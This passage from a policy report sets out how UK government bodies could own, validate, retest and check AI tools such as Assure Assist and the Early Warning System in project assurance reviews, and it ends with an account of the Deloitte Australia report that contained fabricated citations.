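| Subject | What the Public Sector Fraud Authority published | What NISTA would need to settle for Assure Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The authority's Data Analytics Service, with a "Deputy Director" as senior responsible owner. Deloitte consultants helped to build the tool, but the firm has no access to it or its data | Which post at NISTA owns it, and what i.AI and the Cabinet Office still do |
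| Purpose | Drafting fraud risk assessments from a defined set of documents | Which of the four uses it permits, at which gates and for whose reviews |
| Human involvement | A qualified assessor judges the relevance and quality of each risk, and experts amend the draft | Who checks the findings, and who looks for what the tool missed |
| Scale | 143 users, with capacity for up to 1,000 assessments a year | How many reviews use it, and whether that is still a trial |
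| Documents | No personal information. The system deletes uploads when a run ends and drafts after an hour | The highest marking allowed, who has access and when files disappear |
| Impact assessment | Approved by the senior responsible owner on 4 March 2025 | Who approved it, when, and for which model |

Even a good record has limits as evidence of accountability. The standard requires only the tool owner's job title, so the owner's name would have to appear in the decision register. The officials who publish the records check them for clarity and completeness but do not assess the tools. Records can also become out of date. The fraud authority updated its record in May 2026, when the tool moved into wider testing. The tool now runs on GPT-5.2, which did not exist when the senior responsible owner approved the impact assessment. The authority may well have reviewed the risks since then,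 but the record gives no date for a later review.

### How the scope drifts

A reviewer with a deadline may ignore Assure Assist and paste the risk register into a general chatbot. More officials now know how to use chatbots well. Government Project Delivery has set up a library of prompts for project staff, and 120 members of the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate scheme, have attended its prompting masterclasses. But NISTA's review toolkit doesn't cover whether reviewers may use a chatbot on a programme's papers. The public wouldn't learn of such use from the transparency records either, since the policy excludes individual civil servants' ad hoc use of tools such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings.

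Switching to another tool reopens all three decisions. NISTA should appoint a tool owner for general chatbots in assurance reviews, even though it didn't build them, and the owner should publish one list of permitted uses. Without such a list, a team drawn from several departments could put the same contract into several departments' systems. A complete ban would be simpler but hard to enforce. Reviewers are also more likely to break the rules if the approved tool is slow or its permitted uses are too narrow to help much.

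Scope can also drift when a pilot becomes routine, even if nobody changes tools. The Government Analysis Function already describes Scout as "now in operation". *i.AI's approach to evaluation* describes five stages that the incubator's products pass through: scoping, incubation, alpha, beta and scaling. Each move to a new stage would be a natural time for the tool owner to retest anything that has changed and then make a dated decision about permitted uses.

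A sponsor's agreement to a trial shouldn't count as agreement to routine use. A sponsor who let a team try Scout alongside its normal reading agreed to much less than one whose reviewers start from the tool's list. Once everyone else is using the tool, the assurance lead will also feel they have to justify refusing it, whereas during the trial they had to justify using it. Recording the decision on whether to use the tool for each review, including any refusal, makes it less likely to become compulsory by habit.

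The tool may also spread to reviews for which nobody has approved it. The announcement that Assure Assist was ready covered only reviews of projects on the central portfolio, but in the foreword to NISTA's annual report, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury hopes that guidance and AI tools will improve project delivery across all of government. The tool owner should decide whether departments may use Assure Assist in their own reviews, and each department's assurance coordinator would then decide whether it suits a given review. i.AI published the early code, so a department could also run its own copy. That department would then need its own tool owner, because NISTA couldn't reasonably answer for software it doesn't control.

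Ownership can shift when a tool passes from its developers to its users. In the instructions for the early version of Scout, which the Cabinet Office copied from i.AI, the developers call it an "incubation project" and encourage teams to evaluate its performance before using it in assurance. That was a fair warning, but it left whoever adopted the code to decide whether the tool was suitable.

The UK Government's *AI governance*, an update to the Playbook, covers much of what a handover should include. Departments should keep an inventory of their AI systems that records each one's purpose, owner and key dates. Teams should establish who has authority to change the model's code and how new staff will learn to maintain it. They should also be able to roll back an update. NISTA can't really control Assure Assist unless it can switch the tool off, and because the tool runs on the Cabinet Office's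 cloud, NISTA needs an agreement with the Cabinet Office about who can suspend the service.

The builder can propose a transfer, but the operating body has to accept it. NISTA's chief executive should appoint the new tool owner by name, and that person should accept in writing the permitted uses, the known faults and the power to withdraw the tool. Until then, the current owner should keep the role. If nobody can say who that is, the assurance lead should leave the tool out of the review.

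## Validating the tool and accepting its errors

Nobody can accept a tool's faults in writing without knowing what they are and how often they occur. The public evidence for Assure Assist consists of three figures. In 2025 Government Project Delivery reported that the tool, then called Scout, was "over 90% accurate in mimicking human judgement" on lines of enquiry and helped review teams halve their preparation time. In 2026 it put the tool's accuracy in identifying appropriate lines of enquiry at 92.5 per cent, based on beta testing that finished by June 2025. The two accuracy figures probably come from the same test, but there appears to be no public account of how the testers ran it.

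Apolitical's *The Teal Book wins HM Treasury's Innovation of the Year Award* calls 92.5 per cent an early result and says six departments took part in testing, on both live and recently concluded reviews. The Government Analysis Function's *Unlocking the potential of major projects' data* mentions a trial in 11 reviews, which may be part of the same exercise. A tool owner would still need to know what the testers counted, how many cases they checked and who decided which answers were right.

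### What 92.5 per cent could mean

"Accuracy" could refer to several different things here. The table gives three plausible readings, each based on 37 correct answers out of 40.

| What the testers may have counted | What 37 out of 40 would mean | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's suggestions that reviewers thought worth pursuing | Reviewers rejected three suggestions | Every problem the tool failed to suggest |
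| The reviewers' own lines of enquiry that the tool also found | The tool missed three | How many useless suggestions came with the good ones |
| Workbook questions on which the tool and the reviewers agreed about whether there was a concern | They disagreed on three | Whether the tool missed those concerns or invented them |

The phrase "appropriate lines of enquiry" suggests that reviewers marked the tool's suggestions, while "mimicking human judgement" suggests that someone compared its list with the reviewers' own. If reviewers only marked suggestions, the figure does not measure how many problems the tool missed. For example, if the tool made 37 good suggestions but missed ten other problems, it found 37 out of 47, or 79 per cent.

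Agreement on workbook questions could be even more misleading. Suppose reviewers find a real concern on only five of 40 questions. A tool that never raised a concern would agree with them on the other 35 and score 87.5 per cent. A tool that scored 92.5 per cent could still have missed three of the five. Ratings have the same problem. According to NISTA's catalogue entry for Scout, 89 per cent of major projects had an amber or red rating for on-time delivery in 2023, so a program that rated every project amber or red without reading any documents would have been right 89 per cent of the time.

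Testing more cases also gives a more precise estimate of the tool's accuracy. If the testers checked 40 lines of enquiry and 37 were correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true accuracy rates compatible with that result) would run from about 80 to 97 per cent, so the tool might be wrong about one line in five or one in thirty. If they checked 400 and 370 were correct, the interval would narrow to about 90 to 95 per cent.

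Even those intervals are too narrow if the tool's mistakes cluster, as they probably do. For example, badly scanned papers could cause the tool to get many questions about the same programme wrong. Suppose the 400 lines came from 11 reviews, about 36 from each, and results within a review had a modest correlation of 0.1. The usual statistical correction would then treat them as only about 88 independent lines, and the interval would widen to roughly 85 to 96 per cent. Testing more programmes would therefore help more than adding questions about the same ones.

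An average doesn't show how serious the mistakes were, because missing an out-of-date organisation chart counts the same as missing the withdrawal of a parent company's guarantee.

### Whether the reviewers were right

A test of how well a tool mimics human judgement treats the humans as correct. If Assure Assist finds a real problem that the reviewers overlooked, the test counts the finding as an error. If the tool and the reviewers all overlook annex F, the test counts that as a success or doesn't count it at all. The tool could score highly by missing the same problems as its users, even though a second reader is most useful for finding problems the first one missed.

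Reviewers also disagree with each other, and nobody seems to have published how often. If two accredited teams given the same bundle would choose the same lines of enquiry only 80 per cent of the time, a tool that matched one of them 92.5 per cent of the time would be matching it surprisingly often. A likely explanation is that the team saw the tool's list before settling its own.

This could easily happen in a live review, where reviewers use the tool while they form their views. Concluded reviews avoid that problem because the team chose its lines of enquiry without the tool's help. But someone must check that the test bundle contains only what the team had at the time, and not, for example, a later action plan listing the team's concerns. The developers must also keep the test reviews separate from any they used to adjust the tool, or they will be testing it on questions whose answers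 they have already seen.

Government Project Delivery describes the time saving in terms of preparation time, while Apolitical reports a 50 per cent reduction in "document analysis time". Preparation also includes the planning meeting, talking to colleagues and arranging interviews. If a reviewer spends 12 of 20 preparation hours on documents, halving the document time saves six hours, or 30 per cent of the total. Neither account makes clear whether it counts the time spent checking the tool's findings, as it should.

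Measuring a saving also requires a comparison. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to consider an experiment first and, whatever method they choose, to describe the comparison group clearly. The reviewers might have estimated how long they would normally take, or the testers might have timed similar teams without the tool. Estimates are more easily biased by enthusiasm for the tool. Completed reviews are little help here, because a team that repeated its preparation would already know the material.

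A more informative test would take perhaps 30 concluded reviews that the developers hadn't used. Two experienced reviewers would read each full bundle separately, without the tool, and list the problems they found. A third would settle their disagreements and mark which problems were serious. The testers would then run the tool several times on each bundle, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. They would count the problems it found, missed and invented.

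Testers could also plant problems so that they knew some of the answers. The energy department already does something similar when it trains staff to check analytical models, by having them practise on a sabotaged model. For Assure Assist, a tester might put a 30-day withdrawal clause in an annex, a contradictory date in a chart and an outdated cost in a spreadsheet. This would be particularly useful because Apolitical reports that the tool can read charts and images, which it might do much less well than it reads prose.

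The size of such a test depends on how much certainty the tool owner wants. To measure a catch rate of around 90 per cent to within five percentage points, the testers would need about 140 independent problems, and more if the problems cluster by programme. A clean record on a small test is weak reassurance, because a tool that catches all 30 serious problems in a test could still miss nearly one in ten in use.

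This would test the tool by itself. To find out whether reviewers do better with it, NISTA would have to compare teams with and without it, as the Los Angeles researchers did with law students. Running two full reviews of one programme would be expensive, but two small teams could each spend a day on the same old bundle.

### False alarms and missed warnings

There are no comparable figures for the Early Warning System. NISTA has reported only that it has "already proved helpful", and descriptions of what it predicts vary. Grindlay says it indicates poor project performance. In 2025 Government Project Delivery described a tool, presumably the same one, that predicts when projects might need to "course correct". According to NISTA's annual report, the system flags projects at risk of moving to red. A project can perform poorly for a year without turning red, so nobody can measure the system's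 accuracy until someone chooses which outcome it should predict and within what time, such as turning red within two quarters.

To illustrate what to measure, suppose that ten of 70 projects not currently rated red will turn red. The tool catches 80 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 60.

| | Turns red | Doesn't turn red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 6 | 14 |
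| Not flagged | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 10 | 60 | 70 |

A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent still means that six of the 14 flags are false. A flagged project is slightly more likely than not to turn red, which would justify a phone call but not a damning conclusion. The tool is right about 62 of the 70 projects, or 89 per cent, but a worthless tool that never flagged anything would be right about 60, or 86 per cent.

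The result also depends on how common trouble is. If only five of the 70 projects were going to turn red, the same tool would give four correct flags and six or seven false ones. The April 2026 reform kept only the most complex and important projects in the central portfolio, so a system trained on the old portfolio may now be applied to projects with a quite different failure rate.

Somebody has to weigh missed projects against false alarms. If the tool owner made the system more sensitive, it might catch nine of the ten projects but wrongly flag 20 per cent of the rest. That would mean one more correct warning and six more false alarms. The extra warning would be worth having if each flag led to a ten-minute call, but perhaps not if it led to a review. A data scientist can calculate how many false alarms come with each extra correct warning, but someone who knows what NISTA will do with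 the flags should decide how many to accept.

Even a good test would leave a lot of uncertainty, because few projects turn red in a year. If a tool caught eight out of ten such projects, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 49 to 94 per cent. To narrow that range, testers could combine several years of records, although older projects may have followed different rules.

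Many of the ratings also come from the sponsors of the programmes the system is assessing, while others come from NISTA. The test may therefore use ratings from two kinds of judge as its answers, and one kind has an interest in the result.

Suppose the eight projects that the tool correctly flagged are in serious trouble, but the sponsors of three of them keep reporting amber. NISTA's records would then show five correct flags and nine false alarms. If developers retrained the system on those records, it would learn to stop flagging projects like those three.

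The error can also go the other way. A flag may lead NISTA to review a project and replace the sponsor's amber with its own red. The records would then show a successful forecast, even if the project's condition was the same and the rating changed only because NISTA made it instead of the sponsor. Sponsors rate most of the projects that NISTA isn't actively monitoring. NISTA values the system most for these projects, but its usefulness is also hardest to confirm for them.

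NISTA could reduce the problem by scoring the system separately against NISTA's own ratings and against sponsors' ratings. It could also compare flags with later changes to a project's cost and completion date, which leave less room for opinion, although departments supply those figures too. To find out what the system misses, NISTA would need to closely review a few randomly chosen unflagged projects. Otherwise almost all its independent evidence will come from projects that somebody was already worried about.

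### Testing, checking fit and accepting error

i.AI encouraged teams to evaluate the early version of Scout for themselves, but a review team with a few days to read up to 150 documents can't also run a proper trial of a language model.

The code does come with automated tests. In the Cabinet Office's copy, they load an example project and evaluate it against example criteria, and they fail if someone changes the number of documents or their contents. They help a programmer check whether an update has broken the software, but passing them is no evidence that the tool would find a withdrawn guarantee in a real Gate 3 bundle.

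NISTA should give each part of the work to someone able to do it. The tool owner is accountable for testing the tool across many programmes. The assurance lead confirms that the results apply to the review at hand. A named person, normally the tool owner, accepts the remaining error within a limit that NISTA's senior leaders have set.

Teams should set the limit on errors before they see a tool's results. A team that has spent a year on a tool and found that it catches 83 per cent of serious problems will start to see 80 per cent as a reasonable target. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the British public sector, calls for teams to document performance targets, such as a maximum acceptable error rate, at the start of a project, and for senior responsible owners and governance boards to decide whether to go ahead based on the evidence.

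The assurance lead doesn't need to repeat the statistics, but should know what kinds of programme and document the testers used. Our case-management system is a digital programme at Gate 3, so the accuracy figure may not apply if the testers used mainly road and rail projects at Gate 0. The lead should also ask whether the tests used the current review criteria and whether the bundle contains anything unusual, such as handwritten minutes or large spreadsheets. If the lead can't tell from the test report whether the figure applies, they should assume it doesn't until the tool owner can explain what was tested.

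Testing never reduces a tool's error to zero, so someone must decide separately whether to accept what remains. Suppose, generously, that the tool finds 92.5 per cent of real problems and that a programme has ten. If its misses are independent, the tool will miss at least one problem in 54 per cent of such reviews. That may be acceptable if reviewers find most of the missed problems by reading and interviewing, but the person who accepts the error should see it expressed as the share of reviews in which the tool misses something.

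A useful acceptance would give the version tested, the errors found, the precautions required and an expiry date. In an invented example, the tool owner might accept that version 3 missed 11 of 120 serious problems at Gate 3, mostly in annexes. The acceptance would require a person to read every financial annex, and would expire at the end of June or at the next change of model. A review team leader could not act on a statement such as "Validated at over 90 per cent accuracy".

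If the results exceed the limit, the tool owner shouldn't be able to accept them alone. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes senior leaders responsible for setting an organisation's risk appetite and tolerance levels. For a tool that serves all of NISTA's reviews, the chief executive should decide on any exception in their own name.

### How government checks its other models

The government's guidance on the quality of analysis, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), already has a method for dividing this kind of work. The guidance covers analysis from spreadsheets to AI, and the new edition adds advice on "black box" models, whose workings are hidden or hard to explain. *The AQuA Book* sets out four roles, and one individual is accountable for each, even if a team fills it. The last column of the table is a suggestion for Assure Assist.

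| Role | Duty | Who might hold it for Assure Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Sets out what the analysis is for, agrees the approach and accepts the result as fit for purpose | The tool owner |
| Analyst | Designs the work, carries it out and checks it | The lead analyst in NISTA's Data and Insight team |
| Assurer | Checks the analyst's work independently and reports errors | An analyst from another department |
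| Approver | Scrutinises both and confirms that the assurance was adequate | A senior analyst at the Treasury |

One person can hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. Assure Assist needs that separation because the official accounts of its accuracy come from the organisations that developed and promoted it. Those accounts may be right, but there's no public sign that anyone independent has checked them. The book suggests borrowing a reviewer from another department, an academic institution or the Government Actuary's Department. It also mentions that HM Revenue and Customs has a small team that independently reviews a sample of its most important models.

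To be a proper commissioner, the tool owner should come from the side of NISTA that runs reviews, not from the team that builds the software, because otherwise they would be accepting their own team's work. The book notes that some organisations call the approver the "senior responsible officer", which can cause confusion because this is yet another SRO who isn't the programme's sponsor.

The Government Analysis Function's rules on tolerating risk suit the decision to accept a tool's errors. Analysts can tolerate a low risk of damaging errors, but shouldn't tolerate a medium risk without the commissioner's agreement. A high risk calls for more checks, ending the work or transferring the risk. If the organisation must tolerate a high risk, the commissioner should fully understand it. The Treasury's rules on public money make the accounting officer, who sits above analysts and commissioners,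 accountable for having proper assurance processes, although the officer may assign the task to a senior leader.

The book also distinguishes verification, which checks that analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its users and their purpose. Scout's automated tests are mostly verification. For validation, the book includes sensitivity and specificity among the measures. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a tool catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. In the early-warning example, sensitivity is 80 per cent and specificity is 90 per cent. Publishing both measures for Assure Assist would settle much of the uncertainty about what the 92.5 per cent figure means.

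Assure Assist needs more testing the more time it saves. The best argument for lighter testing is the same book's principle that effort should be in proportion to risk. Analysis that forms only one part of a broad body of evidence needs less assurance than analysis on which a decision depends, and Assure Assist's findings are only one part of a review. But if a team uses the tool to halve its reading, the rest of its evidence is thinner.

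A department can do all this and still make a mistake. The Department for Education miscalculated schools' funding allocations for 2024–25, and its quality checks missed the error. The department reviewed what had gone wrong, then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility and learning openly. NISTA could follow that example the first time Assure Assist misses something important, so that people outside the affected review can learn from it.

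### Separate duties for makers and users

The AQuA Book's roles work best when one organisation controls the analysis. Health care in England has longer experience of software that one organisation makes and another uses. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards, introduced in 2009, that give makers and users separate duties. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, who must manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 covers the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use the software.

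The manufacturer writes a safety case report that sets out the risks it found and the controls it built in. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must share this report with the organisation that uses the software. The report also lists "transferred" controls, which work only if the user carries them out. The user must then assess the risks in its own setting. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers' documents to be good enough for users to make an informed assessment, so a vague assurance that the product is safe isn't enough.

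This would suit Assure Assist if departments start using it in their own reviews. NISTA would be in the manufacturer's position and each department in the hospital's. If NISTA's tests showed that the tool performs poorly on annexes, NISTA could use its report to transfer a control to the department, requiring somebody to read the financial annexes in full. A department's assurance coordinator who couldn't spare anyone to do that would have a clear reason not to use the tool. If the coordinator went ahead anyway and the team missed the guarantee in annex F, the department should answer for not assigning a reader. NISTA should answer for the omission if it had known about the weakness and left it out of the report.

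Within NISTA, the same split would apply less formally between the tool owner and the assurance lead. The tool owner should still put the transferred controls in writing, because assurance leads can hardly be accountable for precautions they weren't told about.

The NHS standards are an imperfect model. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, last reviewed in 2023, describes its guidance for adopters as legally required. But NHS England says that health bodies must for now "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than complying with them. Parliament has since created stronger powers for future versions, and these also cover IT providers.

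NHS England also held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but they found gaps on AI and on how systems interact. They also thought that monitoring after launch needed strengthening and that enforcement of compliance was insufficient. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on improving the standards. After 17 years and thousands of trained safety officers, checking what happens once people are using the software still seems to be the weakest part of the system. Assurance reviewers should expect the same difficulty, especially as a missed business risk may take years to show up.

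### A matrix of names

Kim and colleagues' matrix covers more of a tool's life than either the AQuA Book's roles or the NHS standards. One axis lists the people involved, who are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects. The other lists the stages, which are deciding whether AI is worth using, collecting data, and building, testing, introducing and monitoring the model. Each cell shows how far that group is involved at that stage. Assessors interview the people named and collect evidence such as data, code and test results.

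They then grade each part of the work twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Separate grades would be useful for Assure Assist, because its developers could have followed an exemplary process and still produced a tool that misses annexes, or produced a good tool by luck with no record of how they tested it. The lowest overall grade goes to systems that assessors had too little access to judge. Anyone outside government assessing Assure Assist from public material would have to give it that grade, however good the tool is.

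In two small trials, the researchers interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool and seven about the housing system. The tagging trial showed that their interview guide lacked questions for some roles and stages, which they fixed before the housing trial. That first trial also included no end-users, and the firm had already shut the tool down, so any recommendations came too late for it. The housing system was still in testing, when changes are easier to make, and three of the seven interviewees were its future users.

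Three others in the housing trial were each designer, developer and deployer. The matrix allows this, and small teams often can't avoid it, but the people who built a system were also responsible for piloting and validating it. A tool owner who filled in the matrix for Assure Assist might find the same overlap, and could use the AQuA Book's rule to bring in someone else as assurer.

The six outside experts judged whether the method was sound and likely to work after a ten-minute presentation, but they did not use it. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and think a real test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that followed organisations over time to see whether their AI systems improved. For now, the matrix is best treated as a good way to find work that nobody is doing.

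### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version tested. The government has funded further development of Assure Assist since its beta test, and the language model may have changed too. The 92.5 per cent figure might now be too low, if a newer model reads text more accurately, or too high, if an update has damaged the search. It also doesn't cover the tool's chatbot, which answers whatever a reviewer asks.

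CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) stresses that testing should be repeated and should also cover changes. The *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* framework gives new data, a new model release and changes to the software's processing steps as reasons to retest. For the two tools here, that would mean at least the following.

| What changes | Example | What to retest |
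|---|---|---|
| The language model | The supplier replaces or withdraws the version in use | The full set of test bundles, before any live review uses the new model |
| The search, instructions or ranking | Developers alter how the tool divides documents or orders its findings | The full set, with particular attention to problems that the old version found |
| The review criteria | NISTA revises a gate workbook | Questions affected by the revision |
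| The documents | Programme teams start submitting AI-drafted risk registers | A sample of the new documents, with planted problems |
| The use or the users | Departments adopt the tool, or reviewers start using it for drafting | The new use, on programmes like those the new users review |
| The project data | Departments adopt the Project Data Standard, published in December 2025 | The Early Warning System's catch and false-alarm rates |
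| The portfolio | The April 2026 reform removes more than half the projects | The same rates, on the projects that remain |
| Experience | A reviewer finds a serious problem that the tool missed | Similar cases, to see whether it was a one-off |

Some of these events have already happened. The portfolio has shrunk, the data standard is out, and NISTA has updated parts of its review toolkit. NISTA may have retested both tools after each one, but it has published no results.

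A minor change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the results page, shouldn't require the whole test and keep the tool out of service for a month. The tool owner could keep a standard set of old bundles for routine checks. Running them would take a few hours, and marking the results would take longer. Developers will gradually learn what is in the set and adjust the tool to suit it, perhaps unintentionally, so the independent assurer should hold back some bundles and replace a few each year.

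Gradual changes, such as longer programme papers or more papers arriving as slides, are harder to notice than a new model. An acceptance should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if nobody has reported a change. The Government Analysis Function suggests a similar "sunset date" for data, after which someone should refresh or review it.

Suppliers can also change a model without much warning. The tool owner should record the exact model version used in each test and review, and ask the supplier for notice before it changes. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the tool owner should suspend the tool until the standard tests are complete, and the assurance lead should tell any team partway through a review to go back to reading the documents themselves.

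## Using the tool's output in a review

By the time a review team leader opens Assure Assist's findings, other people have approved the tool, tested it and agreed to put the programme's papers into it. The leader is accountable for what the team does with the findings. This involves five decisions, which NISTA already assigns to the leader or the team. The records in the table are suggestions, and most would take a line or two in the decision register.

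| Decision | Who makes it | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents people must read for themselves | The leader, after talking to the team | A reading list with a name beside each document, or "tool only" |
| Which of the tool's lines of enquiry to pursue or drop | The team, with the leader accountable | A register entry for each leading finding the team drops |
| What to add to the tool's list | The team, with the leader accountable | Each reviewer's own list of concerns, dated before anyone opened the tool, and the additions that came from it |
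| Whether a finding holds up in interviews | The reviewers who held the interviews, with the leader settling disagreements | The source page, the interviews (by code) and the result |
| What supports the rating | The team, with the leader accountable | A half-page note tying each main reason to evidence that a person has checked |

### What to read before opening the tool

A leader who divides up the reading can now assign a paper to nobody and rely on the tool's summary. NISTA limits this option in its guide to preparing the report, which says the team is expected to review at least every product on the "Project Documentation" list in the gate workbook. A team could argue that reading a summary counts as reviewing, but that argument would be weak if the summary turned out to be wrong.

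Say the bundle for our case-management system has 120 documents, and 30 of them are on NISTA's list. The tool owner's tests show that the tool is poor at annexes, so Morgan, the team leader, adds the ten financial annexes. The four reviewers divide these 40 between them and leave the other 80 to the tool. If one of the 80 is later found to contain an important warning, the reading list will show that Morgan chose to leave it to the tool.

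Before anyone opens the tool's findings, each reviewer writes down five to ten concerns from their own reading, with page numbers, and sends the list to the assurance lead. Reviewers can't easily forget the tool's findings once they have seen them, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that good intentions won't fully protect them from being influenced.

This takes time, so a team that reads 40 documents first will probably save less than the reported half of its preparation time. A team that doesn't have the time could ask one reviewer to work without the tool until the interviews begin. That reviewer should be the one who knows most about the programme's biggest risk, which in our example is the supplier's finances.

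### Opening the links

A source link can expose a false finding only if the reviewer checks that the page supports the finding, not just that it exists. The reviewer also needs to check whether a later document has superseded the page, as the parent company's guarantee superseded page 40 of the business case.

Someone should open the link for every finding the team pursues. The team can drop trivial findings in groups, with one register entry for a batch of out-of-date organisation charts, for example, but a leading finding about money, safety or the law should have its own entry. It would also be sensible to let any reviewer keep a finding open until the end of the first day's interviews, since dropping a good one does more harm than asking one extra question.

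A leader may also want to know how reliable the tool has been on this bundle. Suppose it produces 60 findings, of which three are wrong, and a reviewer checks ten at random. The chance that all three errors are among the 50 unchecked findings is 50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58, or about 57 per cent, so the reviewer has about a 43 per cent chance of catching at least one.

| Findings checked | Chance of catching at least one of the three | Chance of catching all three | Time at five minutes each |
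|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | Under 0.1% | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 43% | 0.4% | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 71% | 3% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 32 | 90% | 14% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 5 hours |

If three of the tool's 60 findings are wrong, a reviewer would need to check 32 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. Even if 12 were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no wrong findings about 9 per cent of the time. The sample must be random because checking the tool's ten top-ranked findings would probably make it look more accurate than it is.

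A team of four can check all 60 findings if each member spends 75 minutes, so sampling is hard to justify. Sampling better suits the assurance lead, who oversees several reviews and may have time to check only two findings from each. Checking two findings gives a 10 per cent chance of catching an error in one review. Over 20 reviews with the same error rate, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 87 per cent. Light checks can therefore reveal a persistent fault in the tool, though they do little to protect any single programme.

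Whoever does the sampling should decide beforehand what to do if the sample contains an error. A reasonable rule is that if even one finding in the sample is wrong, the team checks every remaining link. Without a rule, a busy reviewer will be tempted to treat the error as a one-off.

### Looking for what the tool missed

Opening all 60 links would not show the team a 61st problem that the tool missed. To find omissions, the team has to start from something other than the tool's list.

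The reviewers' own lists are the best place to start. Suppose a reviewer has written that the supplier's parent can withdraw its guarantee at 30 days' notice, citing annex F, and the tool's findings don't mention it. The team adds the concern and records that a reviewer raised it. The team should also tell the tool owner, because this is a real example of an omission and takes no extra work to collect.

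The two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many problems everyone missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the reviewers listed 12 concerns that proved sound, the tool listed 20, and eight were on both lists. The tool caught eight of the reviewers' 12, or two-thirds. If it also caught two-thirds of all the problems, there are about 30 in total. The lists contain 24 different problems, which leaves about six that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the two lists are independent, and people and software both tend to notice the obvious problems. With numbers this small the estimate is only a guide, but a leader who gets an estimate of 15 missed problems should probably order more reading.

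Some omissions occur because documents are missing from the bundle. A reviewer can compare the bundle with the workbook's list in a few minutes, and should do so before running the tool so that the programme team has time to send what is missing. The review team can also ask the tool to answer every workbook question, even if the answer is "nothing found". The reviewer can then see and follow up a gap, such as no findings on supplier finances, that a ranked list of problems wouldn't show. To check a gap, the reviewer should open the document most likely to contain the answer rather than ask the tool to confirm that nothing is there.

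Interviews can reveal problems that aren't in any of the documents. A good closing question is "What should we have asked you about?" An interviewee might say that the supplier's project manager resigned last week.

### From interviews to a rating

When interviewing the finance director, it is better for a reviewer to start with "What would happen if the supplier ran short of money?" and bring up the finding afterwards. Opening with "The papers suggest the supplier's funding isn't confirmed" tells the director what to talk about. If the director raises the guarantee unprompted, that is stronger evidence than agreement with a statement the reviewer has just read out.

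Agreement between interviewees can also be less independent than it looks. The finance director and the programme manager may both confirm a finding because they have read the same page of the business case. The team should ask how each person knows. A call to the parent company's treasurer would be better evidence than three interviewees repeating what they read on page 40.

At the daily meeting with the sponsor, the leader should give the source page along with any concern that began with the tool's output. The sponsor can then correct a misreading that evening, before the team relies on it.

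The rating itself needs care because it combines documents, interviews and experience. Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril found in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a 2025 review for the British research funder UKRI, that language models summarise large documents efficiently and reliably but are much less reliable at synthesising evidence. That fits using the tool to help find pages and having people decide what those pages show together.

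NISTA wants each risk in the report "clearly evidenced", but it allows for professional judgement where no clear evidence exists either way. Reviewers therefore can't be required to prove every point in the note supporting the rating. For each main reason, the note should cite a document that someone has read and, where possible, an interview. It should never cite the tool, because the tool's wording only points to evidence.

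The leader can then test the tool's influence by striking out every reason that began as an AI finding. If the rating would change from amber to green, that influence is large. This is acceptable, but a reviewer who didn't handle those findings should check them again before the leader presents the draft.

The final check must come after the last use of AI. If someone checks every reference on Thursday and asks a chatbot to tidy the report on Friday, nobody has checked the version the sponsor receives.

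### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

An Australian case shows how much damage that last step can cause. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to carry out an independent assurance review of its Targeted Compliance Framework. Under this system, people on income support can have payments suspended, reduced or cancelled if they don't meet requirements such as looking for work.

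Deloitte used AI twice, and the first use went through a proper process. Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter that it had written a proposal covering the tools, the risks and the precautions. After its own assessment, the employment department agreed to let a ChatGPT-based tool, running on the department's own cloud account, analyse the system's computer code.

Deloitte's staff used AI a second time when preparing the reports for issue. They used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, they entered the list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. Staff had received training on reviewing AI output against source materials. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

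The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also had a chance to catch the errors. Its *Documents Released Under FOI* includes a list of "initial formatting issues" that an official sent Deloitte on Tuesday 1 July 2025. Nine of the 12 items were broken web links and the other three concerned page numbers. The official planned to send any further comments by Wednesday evening, and Deloitte delivered the final report on Friday. The citations for the invented books that later caused the scandal had no web links, so a check for broken links would not have found them. The released emails show who asked for the corrections but not who decided that the report was good enough to accept.

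The department published the 237-page report that month. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the problem and told the media that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department examples, including a journal article with the wrong title and two books that their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed did not exist. The report cited the article to support a recommendation, although the journalist thought the article argued against Deloitte's position.

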